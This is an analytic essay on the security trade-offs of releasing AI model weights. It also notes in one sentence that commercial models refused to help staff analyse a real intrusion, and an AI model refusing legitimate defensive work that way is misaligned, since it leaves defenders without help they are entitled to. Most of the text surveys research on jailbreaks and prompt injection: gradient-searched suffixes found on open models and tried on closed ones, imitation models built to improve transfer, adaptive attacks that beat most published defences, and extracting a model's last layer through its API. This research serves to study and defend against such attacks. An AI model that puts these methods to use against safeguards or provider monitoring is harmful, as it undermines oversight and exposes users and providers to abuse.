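The last factor is how hard it is to spread the solution. The owner of a website can fix it for every user at once, but the maker of a door lock has to persuade each building's owner to replace it. Even a thousand volunteers help little if the problem has no fix or if nobody installs the fix.

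### Software flaws, master keys, pathogens and nuclear engineering

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw themselves, since that is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Together these facts make a reasonable case for publishing a flaw once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

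Physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. He acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing such flaws was normal in his own field, computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

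The value of publishing research on a pathogen depends on the disease. Research on a dangerous virus may be worth publishing if it helps others develop a treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses are hard to counter, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

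Nuclear engineering is the clearest case against publication. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. The research would have made countries such as India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but would hardly have helped them protect their own. People who build bunkers need to know roughly how large the explosion will be, but the design of a centrifuge doesn't help them. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, however, that the spread of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, because attackers then have to fear retaliation.

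### Why AI may favour attackers

AI systems can imitate people, so misuse of AI often exploits the ordinary ways people deal with one another. In 2019 the press reported that criminals had used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. They succeeded because people recognise each other by voice. That habit is useful and deeply ingrained, and people can't patch it like software.

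Some researchers suggested warning the public that text might be fake. But checking everything one reads is a burden, and people who learn to distrust false information may come to distrust true information too.

Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that detection solves the problem. Attackers can train a system to evade a detector, or use the detector to screen their output, as they could with OpenAI's detector. When Grover's makers filtered its articles this way, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the makers retrained the detector on many new examples. Even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch a cloned voice, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing and interrupt genuine conversations.

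The 2020 analysis acknowledges that some governments could reproduce AI research without publication. But it argues that a laboratory should consider every likely attacker, and most have less talent and computing power than a government. In some cases the defenders are large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could probably make the discovery themselves. Publication then helps the attackers more, because they are less likely to have the knowledge already.

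Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They don't recommend secrecy as a general rule.

### How well the argument holds up

Shevlane and Dafoe had little evidence. They interviewed Gokaslan and Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, and drew on public statements, earlier research and press reports. They didn't measure misuse or estimate how large the "significant fraction" is, and they call their analysis preliminary. The analysis gives good reasons to doubt that openness always helps defenders, but developers can't use it to determine which models to withhold.

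The 2020 analysis answers two of the critics well. Zellers had argued that malicious people could easily build their own models, but only some attackers can. Socher had argued that access lets researchers develop protections, but that helps only if a protection exists and people can deploy it.

Their answer to Gokaslan is weaker. He and his colleague had copied GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. If the point was that someone else would publish the model anyway, the framework excludes it. But the copy also showed how easily outsiders could train such a model, and the framework does count this as evidence of independent discovery. For GPT-2, then, the Goldilocks zone was fairly narrow, because many attackers who could have used the weights could also have trained a similar model themselves.

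The argument also depends on the kind of misuse, because the claim that misuse exploits social habits is convincing for fake news and cloned voices but much less so for hacking. If a model finds flaws in software, defenders can run it on their own code and issue ordinary patches. Attackers may still have the advantage. Commey points out that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every patch, and that a patch protects nobody until people install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an early expert poll suggesting that AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

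Defenders also differ in their resources. A social media company can build its own models, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. Even a well-equipped defender may need open weights. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with models behind commercial APIs, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey cautions that nobody knows how often such refusals happen.

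To compare the two sides, Commey puts counterfactual possession into a formula. If an actor finds substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, releasing a model increases that actor's expected capability after *t* years by

*q* × e^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to the actor and e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that they would still have no substitute. Suppose the model is equally useful to both sides, with *q* = 1, and that attackers take five years on average to find a substitute while defenders take eight months. After one year, release has added 0.82 to the attackers' capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. If attackers are the quicker side, defenders gain more, and withholding the model mostly delays the people it was meant to protect.

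Even then, release may do net harm. Unskilled attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly its full value. How each side uses the model also affects the harm, as does the fact that nobody can recall it.

Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards that skilled users could remove was best in 44% of them, and keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18%. These percentages are not probabilities, and the 18% figure ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. Shevlane and Dafoe were right to be tentative, because nobody has measured how long real attackers and defenders take to find substitutes.

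### Structured access

Structured access is an option between publishing a model and withholding it. OpenAI chose it in June 2020 for GPT-3, which customers could use only through an API. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping the weights private: it could earn money from the service, smaller companies could use a model too large for them to run, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before launch and cut off uses such as spam, harassment and deception.

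Shevlane later turned this approach into a general proposal. In *Structured access* (2022), he argues that a developer must restrict how people use a system and also prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around the restrictions. A developer who publishes the weights cannot prevent this.

A developer that runs an API can also learn how people misuse its model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited output length to prevent long misleading articles, then found that the limits had little effect on violations.

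In its 2024 comment, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's models. It added that these hackers could have run the models on their own hardware if the weights had been public. The disruption is good evidence that monitoring catches some capable attackers, but it doesn't show how many went unnoticed or whether those caught moved to another model.

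Structured access gives the developer a lot of power. Shevlane notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit. He suggests handing such decisions to a neutral third party, and says governments might set rules later. Structured access also prevents outside researchers from studying the model's internals, so he proposes giving them deeper access than ordinary customers have. For example, they might send code for the developer to run on the model and receive only the results. It was still unclear how much a developer could reveal this way without helping someone steal the model.

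The arrangement also works only if nobody can download an equally good model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on 42 interviews, attributes GPT-3's protection largely to the cost of training it. Outsiders had copied GPT-2 within months, but about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an equivalent. Leahy was trying again, this time with a group called EleutherAI. He now favoured publication because he wanted a way for researchers with little money to study how such models work. A cloud company offered the group free computing, but a global chip shortage delayed the hardware. By February 2022 the group had released a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

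Shevlane thought that controlling access through an API could still work if several companies offered similar models, as long as all of them guarded against misuse. A single freely available equivalent would undermine it. As of late 2026, open-weight models are only a short time behind closed ones, so an API can control access to a given level of ability for months rather than years.

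## Attacks found on open models and tried on closed ones: the 2023 transfer experiments

Keeping a model behind an API denies attackers its weights, but they may get some of the same help from an open-weight model. They can use the open model's gradients to find an input that gets past its safeguards, then try that input on the closed model. Zou, Wang and colleagues tested this on five commercial models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). When the attack was most effective, GPT-3.5 complied with 87% of the harmful requests and Claude 2 with 2%. Other researchers have reproduced only part of this result, and the 2023 method has mostly failed on newer closed models.

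### How gradients guide a search

A spam filter makes a simple example. Suppose it measures 1,000 features of a message, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀₀, and computes the score

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀,

where each *w* is a weight. It blocks the message if the score is above some threshold. A filter of this kind is called a linear classifier. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that a spammer can raise or lower each feature by 0.1 without spoiling the message.

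The gradient of the score with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. A spammer who has the weights can therefore lower every feature with a positive weight and raise every feature with a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so all 1,000 together reduce it by 1.0.

Without the weights, the spammer has to guess the direction of each change. If they guess at random, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, and it is as likely to rise as to fall. Even the best of a million random attempts would lower it by only about 0.15.

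A spammer who can see the filter's scores can do better by sending the original message, then sending it 1,000 more times with a different feature changed each time. Each change in the score reveals one weight, so after 1,001 queries the spammer knows everything that someone with the weights knew at the start. If the filter reports only whether it blocked the message, each query reveals less, so the spammer needs more queries.

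These queries are enough because a weight in a linear classifier has the same effect on every message. In a language model, the effect of changing one token depends on all the others, so the gradient changes whenever the input does. An API user would have to repeat the measurements after every change, while someone with the weights can just calculate the new gradient.

### Adversarial images and substitute models

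Researchers first studied these attacks on programs that classify images. They found that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, because thousands of tiny changes add up, as they do in the spam filter. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Zou and colleagues cite research on them from 2013 onwards.

An image that fooled one classifier often fooled others too, so attackers could target a model without having its weights. They could send it inputs, record its answers and train a substitute to imitate it. They had the substitute's weights, so they could use its gradients to craft adversarial examples and then try these on the original. An open-weight model can serve as a ready-made substitute.

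The spam filter example also shows why attacks might transfer. Suppose another company's filter has weights of the same size, and 75% of them have the same sign as in the first filter. The changes the spammer chose for the first filter then lower the second filter's score by (750 − 250) × 0.001 = 0.5. If only half of the signs matched, the changes would not affect the second filter's score.

Models may agree in this way because they learn from similar data. Zou and colleagues describe a 2019 theory by Ilyas and others that classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the input can disturb. Two classifiers trained separately on similar pictures would learn many of the same fragile patterns.

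Text attacks also transferred between models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports that phrases crafted to mislead one program that judges whether reviews are positive also cut the accuracy of a program with a different design by 14% to 51%. Zou and colleagues cite two experiments with GPT-2. In one, inputs crafted on the smallest version also worked on a larger one. In the other, about half of the inputs that made GPT-2 produce toxic text also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with private weights. In 2019, OpenAI listed its fears about releasing GPT-2 but did not mention that people might use the weights to attack its future models.

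### Why text is harder to search than images

A gradient accurately predicts the effect of a small change, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. But an attacker can only change a token by replacing it with another, which is a large jump, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate and the attacker still has to test the promising replacements.

Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of numbers that can vary smoothly. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack a model by adjusting these numbers directly. But the adjusted numbers usually don't match any real token, and a public chatbot accepts only text, so this attack works only for someone who runs the model.

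Before 2023, automatic searches for text that would jailbreak a chatbot when added to a prompt had mostly failed. Zou and colleagues changed an existing method so that at each step it considered replacements throughout the added text instead of at one position chosen in advance. In one test, the older method made Llama 2, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, produce an exact harmful sentence 3% of the time, and the new method did so 57% of the time.

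Attackers who work with text have an advantage over those who doctor photographs, because their input doesn't have to look normal to people. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot writes the whole input and doesn't care if part of it is gibberish. But the gibberish makes the attack easier to detect, and several proposed defences filter out inputs to which a language model assigns very low probability.

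### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues looked for a piece of text that would make many models comply with many harmful requests. They scored each candidate by how likely a model was to begin complying when the text followed a request. They added up the scores for 25 requests and several models, so that the search would favour texts that did not depend on the quirks of one model or the wording of one request.

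The researchers used the small open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco, each in two sizes. Both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, whose weights had leaked in early March 2023. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on users' conversations with ChatGPT.

A text optimised on the smaller Vicuna worked on 98% of 100 new requests to the same model. The researchers then took texts optimised on several open models and tried them on five closed ones, using 388 new requests. The table shows how often each closed model complied.

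| Closed model | Request alone | With a text made on Vicuna | With a text made on Vicuna and Guanaco | With any of four texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

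The last column counts a request as a success if at least one of the four texts worked. This figure matters most to an attacker who needs only one answer, but it makes the attack look more reliable than any single text was. The figures for PaLM 2 are also generous, because the researchers collected eight answers to each input and counted a success if any of them complied.

It was hard to predict which closed models an attack would work on. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Claude 2 resisted nearly everything, possibly in part because Anthropic's chat website seemed to filter inputs before they reached the model.

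An attack counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked. A success shows that the model failed to refuse, but not that its answer would have helped anyone cause harm.

Before publishing, the team shared its preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It expected the examples in the paper to stop working.

### What a private search is worth

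Each search ran for 500 steps and tested 512 candidate texts at every step, or about 256,000 in all. It took even more model runs, because the researchers tested each candidate on up to 25 requests and up to four models.

The researchers ran the search on private hardware, where nobody saw it. On a closed API, a search of this size could have got the account banned long before it finished. They then needed at most four attempts per request on the closed models, and they could reuse the same texts for every request.

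Gradients made each of the 256,000 trials more likely to be useful, and privacy made it possible to run that many. A provider can make a search through its API much less efficient by hiding its model's output probabilities, but this does not slow a search on someone else's open model.

A longer private search on open models does not always produce a better attack on closed ones. In the run with four open models, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the text kept improving on the open models. The text had begun to fit the peculiarities of the open models. An attacker can't detect this from the open models alone, so they need at least some queries to the closed model to know which version of the text to use.

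The transferred text alone had worked for most requests on GPT-3.5. One member of the team then reworded the failed requests by trial and error, spending up to 30 seconds on each, and brought the success rate close to 100%.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the searches with the same groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried the resulting texts on a wider range of 13 open models. They subtracted each model's rate of harmful answers without the attack to measure only what the attack added. On average, the texts did not increase the rate of harmful answers from Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B. Texts optimised on one size of Llama 2 did not work reliably on the other.

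The researchers found that models trained to refuse using preferences between answers were clearly harder to attack than models trained mostly to imitate example answers. The first group, Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling, resisted attacks even when the researchers had their weights. The second group, which included Vicuna, refused plain requests fairly often but was easy to attack. An open model that is easy to jailbreak may therefore reveal little about a better-defended one.

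But this difference cannot explain all the results, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 on preferences, and the attack worked on it. Meade and colleagues reproduced that result but found little transfer to GPT-4. They cautioned that OpenAI might have changed its models or added filters since 2023, which outsiders can't check. Their GPT-4 result is therefore good evidence that the attack no longer worked well, but only weak evidence that it had never worked well.

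The results also depend on how researchers judge success. According to Meade and colleagues, the 2023 study checked answers for standard refusal phrases, whereas their own study used a model trained to recognise harmful content. Checking for refusal phrases counts a rambling or irrelevant answer as a success if it contains none of them.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much lower figures than the 2023 study. Its transferred attacks succeeded 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4, but they were already weak on Llama 2, where they worked only 9% of the time.

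### Tests on newer closed models

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried the 2023 method on three closed models, with 100 harmful requests and up to 15 attempts at each. They also sent the requests without the added text the same number of times. GPT-3.5 complied with 99% of the requests with the added text and 56% without it. GPT-4o complied with 15% with it and 7% without it. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 2% with it and 5% without it, so the added text, if anything, made Claude less likely to comply.

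Many papers still report results on GPT-3.5, which make transfer look more reliable than it is on other closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), for example, describes an improved search on Vicuna. The attacks it found worked 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low.

OpenAI's later models show a similar decline. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that the 2023 method succeeded 31% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5. The paper's newer method succeeded 19% of the time on GPT-5. In many of the failed attempts, the model began to write a harmful answer, but a separate filter caught it.

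Attacks on AI agents have transferred poorly too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Attacks developed on small open models succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks transferred between models in the open-weight Qwen family succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time.

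But one model can be seriously vulnerable even when an attack's average success rate is low. Luo and Han also tested another attack, which they group with the transferred ones. It succeeded only 9% of the time on GPT-4o but 44% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted the 2023 method almost completely.

Images remain easier to attack than text, which fits the earlier point that an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly. A company whose model accepts images gives attackers a second kind of input to manipulate. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that images altered with the help of open models misled several commercial models, including successive versions of Claude. Newer versions were not necessarily more resistant.

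OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in these tests. The results show that one well-known method has become clearly less effective, but developers have had three years to prepare for it. The results are less informative about unpublished methods.

### When attacks transfer

Attacks transfer best when one model was fine-tuned from the other. Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data and keep the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who knows which open model a company started from but can't query the fine-tuned version. They fine-tuned five private versions of each of eight open models.

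The 2023 method succeeded about 50% of the time on average using the private model's own weights, and about 22% of the time using only the weights of its open parent. Texts made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna worked 40% of the time on private models descended from Llama 2 7B, but about 9% of the time on descendants of the other seven open parents.

A stronger method used the open parent's internal states to find attacks likely to survive fine-tuning. It succeeded about 76% of the time, more than the 2023 method achieved with the private model's own weights. Further training on human preferences reduced the success rate only moderately. A company that builds on an open model therefore can't assume that keeping its version private will protect it, although a filter around the product could still stop many of these attacks.

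Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also make the two models similar. Zou and colleagues suspected that this explained their high success rate on GPT-3.5, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. It would also help explain the low rate on Claude 2. They could not confirm this from their main results, because the five closed models differed in many other ways.

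Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea more directly. They first measured how similarly 20 open models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found which other prompts produced the closest internal states in each model, then scored how much two models' lists overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They then compared how well more than 10,000 jailbreak attempts transferred between each pair of models. Transfer was always strong between models with high similarity, but varied between models with low similarity.

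The researchers then trained three open models to imitate three others, using only those models' answers to harmless questions. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks found on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they increased the similarity themselves and saw transfer increase.

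The technique is also a modern version of the substitute model. It is difficult for a provider to notice, since the attacker asks the provider's model nothing harmful until the end. Angell and colleagues used open models as the targets, so they didn't show that the technique works on a leading closed model, which may be far larger than any imitator an attacker could train.

The internal states of a model also help explain why some texts transfer better than others. Earlier research had found that a model's internal states differ in a consistent way between requests it treats as harmful and requests it treats as harmless. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives what researchers call the refusal direction, *v*. If *a* is the model's internal state for a request and *a*′ is its state once the attacker has added some text, then

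*a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*

measures how far the text has pushed the model away from refusing.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 attack texts on each of four small open models. Texts that pushed a model's internal activations further away from refusal were more likely to transfer. Requests less strongly associated with refusal in the model were easier to attack. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether the same text would work on both. Measuring the push requires the weights, so access to an open model's weights can help an attacker choose which attacks to try on other models.

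Attacks often transfer better when they are developed on an open model that is hard to attack. Ball and colleagues found that attack texts made on Llama 3.2, which resisted attacks fairly well, transferred better to the more vulnerable Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that attacks also worked more often on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic if they had succeeded on more resistant open models, presumably because a weak model is vulnerable even to attacks that would fail on other models. If so, developers who strengthen the refusals of open models may also make those models more useful for attacking closed ones.

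The choice of open models can greatly change the result. *SALSA* (2026) describes tests of an earlier program that learned to generate attack texts from successful examples. With up to 100 attempts per request, the program succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, its success rate depended heavily on which open models the examples came from, and fell to 22% in one test.

### How far open models expose closed ones

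*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that open weights can increase the success rate of attacks. This is well established for attacks on the open model itself. For attacks on a closed model, the effect depends on how that model is related to the open one, and the weights may matter less than the attacker's chance to practise in private.

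*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) is the best recent evidence that practice on an open model can help an attacker break closed ones. It developed attacks on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by trying them and improving the ones that worked, without using gradients. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks on closed models from OpenAI and Google, 76.7% produced harmful content and 22.5% produced content rated most severe. On Claude models, 15% to 17.5% worked. These rates cover only attacks that had already succeeded on gpt-oss, so an attacker starting from scratch would do worse.

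Anyone could run such a search on gpt-oss through a company that hosts it, but only a private copy would hide the search completely.

Hofer and colleagues found that, on a small Qwen model, a search that used gradients succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a search that used only the model's answers succeeded 45.2% of the time. The gradient search was unstable and would have needed more computing power than the researchers considered reasonable. The search without gradients also worked directly on GPT-5, where about 5% of individual attempts succeeded and about 30% of tasks had at least one success in four attempts. Ordinary access to GPT-5 was therefore more useful for attacking it than the complete weights of a much smaller model.

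That comparison may change as open models improve. Most of the gradient experiments used models with 4 to 13 billion weights. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are hundreds of times larger and only months behind the best closed ones, so they may resemble closed models more closely and make better substitutes. But computing gradients takes much more memory than running a model, and a search may need hundreds of thousands of trials. Few attackers could afford to buy the hardware to do this with a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

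## What attackers achieve without the weights: twelve defences tested in 2025

Attackers can also attack a closed model directly through its ordinary interface. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, mostly with methods that do not need the weights. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against ten of the twelve, although the developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

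### Why the earlier tests were too easy

Developers had usually tested these defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general attack programs that had little computing power and were not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that neither test shows how well a defence would withstand an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes tactics to beat it.

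The researchers gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. Their results are therefore little help in estimating what an attack would cost or whether a provider would notice it before it succeeded.

### Three levels of access and four methods

The study defines three levels of access: the full weights, output probabilities or similar scores, and final outputs only.

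The researchers used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient methods use the weights to guide the search, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to the goal.
- Search methods have a language model write variations on earlier attempts and keep the best for the next round.
- In human red-teaming, people write attacks and revise them after seeing how the system responds.

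For the last of these, the team held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Competitors used prompt injections to attack AI agents in 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and they scored more points for shorter attacks. Collectively, the competitors beat all 40 challenges, but this doesn't show how well a typical competitor did. The search program, which the researchers ran on a selection of the challenges, succeeded 69% of the time.

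### Results

| Kind of defence | How it works | How often the automated attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (three defences) | Extra text tells the model to keep to its task or refuse harmful requests | Above 95% on two, 98% on the third |
| Training on known attacks (three) | Fine-tuning teaches the model to resist examples of attacks | 96%, 100% and 100% |
| Filters (four) | A separate program checks text for signs of an attack | Above 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
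| Hidden checks (two) | The system runs a secret test to see whether an input has changed the model's behaviour | 95% on one; on the other, the attacker could make the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy |

The first two defences in the table had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks. Meta-SecAlign, one of the trained models, let through 2% before the search program raised the figure to 96%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because attacks can fool automated judges. In one early run, the attacking model earned high scores just by repeating a phrase many times.

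The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best. Two of the twelve defences were tested against jailbreaks, where the user wants a harmful answer, and the other ten against prompt injection, where the attacker is usually a third party. So only two of the results are evidence that determined users can get dangerous information from a defended model, though the attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time on those two defences.

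### What the study says about access

Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods, which work on the text directly. Simple gradient programs broke the defences of image classifiers far better than any person could, but human experts still routinely beat automated methods at attacking language models. Gradient searches on language models are also slow and take a lot of computation.

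The researchers tried a gradient attack on only one defence, an added instruction meant to prevent harmful answers. It succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. This doesn't show that the weights added nothing, because both attacks succeeded almost every time, which left little room for a difference to appear. The reinforcement learning attack also used more than the model's answers, because its score depended partly on the probability the model gave to a harmful reply. An ordinary user of an API that returns only text could not have calculated that score.

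Some of the other attackers also had more information than an ordinary user. The program that attacked the filters received each filter's confidence score. Against one of the hidden checks, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of how the check worked. A provider can keep such details secret, but secrecy alone would not have protected this system, because the search usually succeeded without them.

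The study is good evidence that attackers can break many defences without gradients. To learn how much access to the weights adds, researchers would have to attack the same model with and without it, putting equal effort into both attacks.

### A closer comparison from 2026

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *Heads of Security*, which evaluates a new defence against prompt injection. The defence adjusts how much each part of the model attends to untrusted text, such as a web page, so that the model can read the text without following instructions in it. The researchers attacked three versions of gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, using the same 100 goals for both kinds of attack.

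| Version of gpt-oss-20B | Highest success rate of the attack that saw only outputs | Calculations the white-box attack needed to succeed on half the goals |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 97% | About 9 × 10¹⁵ per goal |
| SecAlign, an earlier defence | 85% | About 9 × 10¹⁵ per goal |
| The new defence | 10% | About 3 × 10¹⁶ per goal |

An attacker had little need for the weights against the two weaker versions. Against the strongest, the attack without the weights stalled at 10%, while the white-box attack passed 50% after using about three times as much compute as it had needed against the others.

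A plausible explanation for this difference is that the attack without the weights used reinforcement learning, which learns from successes, and had few successes to learn from. Only 3.2% of its attempts against the new defence succeeded during training. An attacker with the weights can compute gradients, which show which changes would help even when every attempt so far has failed. If this is right, the weights help most against the defences that best resist attacks made without them.

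The comparison still favours the white-box attack, which ran a separate search for each goal and succeeded if any text it found worked. The attack without the weights was developed on different goals and then produced only one text for each new goal. An AI model had also tailored the white-box attack to the new defence over 50 rounds. When gpt-oss was set to reason less before acting, the attack without the weights reached 36%. The gap between 10% and 50% therefore probably overstates the advantage of having the weights.

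Gradient attacks are also improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed white-box methods that succeeded 100% of the time on a version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The 2025 judgement that gradient attacks are unreliable may not last.

Shilov and colleagues also attacked a closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, through its API. An attack trained on Luna's responses succeeded 36% of the time, while attacks trained on the versions of gpt-oss succeeded against Luna at most 6%. As in Hofer and colleagues' tests of GPT-5, attackers did better when they developed their attacks on the closed model itself.

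### What the provider of a closed model keeps

A provider can put several safeguards between the user and the model, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. If three safeguards each missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But the failures are related when an attacker can keep revising a text until it passes every layer. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against several filters combined.

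Filters nevertheless stop many attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review that tested many attacks and defences together, reports that input or output filters cut the success rate of attacks on five open models from about 38% to between 7% and 10%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an output filter that prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks by an adaptive program, while every defence that relied on the model itself eventually failed. But blocking a leak can be easier than recognising harmful advice, which may look like ordinary science.

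Limiting the number of attempts also helps. If attackers have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, as developers' figures suggest, and the tries are independent, each try has about a 6.7% chance of success. An attacker banned after three tries would then have about a 19% chance of succeeding. Real attackers learn as they go, so their first tries are probably their weakest, and an early ban would help even more.

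In the 2026 evaluation, the strongest defences that relied on the model collapsed after 247 to 277 rounds of attack. A provider that closed the attacker's account after 200 rounds would have stopped those campaigns, unless the attacker had another account ready.

Once a provider catches misuse, it can use its logs to find related accounts and work out what else they did. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. These agreements protect confidential work, but they also limit what investigators can see.

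The clearest example of a central repair concerns an attack on the secrecy of the weights themselves.

### Recovering part of a closed model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's public API to recover the last layer of weights from two of the company's models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

Their method relies on how a language model produces its output. The last layer turns an internal state, a list of *h* numbers, into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. Software then converts the scores into probabilities. If *g* is the internal state and *W* stands for the weights of the last layer, the scores are

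*s* = *W* × *g*.

The internal state is much shorter than the list of scores. It may have a few thousand numbers, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. This limits which combinations of scores can occur. In a tiny model with an internal state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, each output is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one flat sheet. Someone who collects enough outputs can tell that the sheet has two dimensions, which gives *h*, and can work out its angle, which reveals most of the information in *W*. The outputs can't show which coordinates the model uses on the sheet, so the recovered layer is equivalent to the original but not identical.

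The same principle works with thousands of dimensions. The researchers checked their method on Pythia 1.4B, an open model. Its outputs stopped adding new dimensions after about 2,048, which is the true length of its internal state. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal state and estimated that recovering the model's whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

This was grey-box access, because the APIs returned some output probabilities or let users adjust how likely the model was to choose particular tokens. An API that offered only text would have revealed much less.

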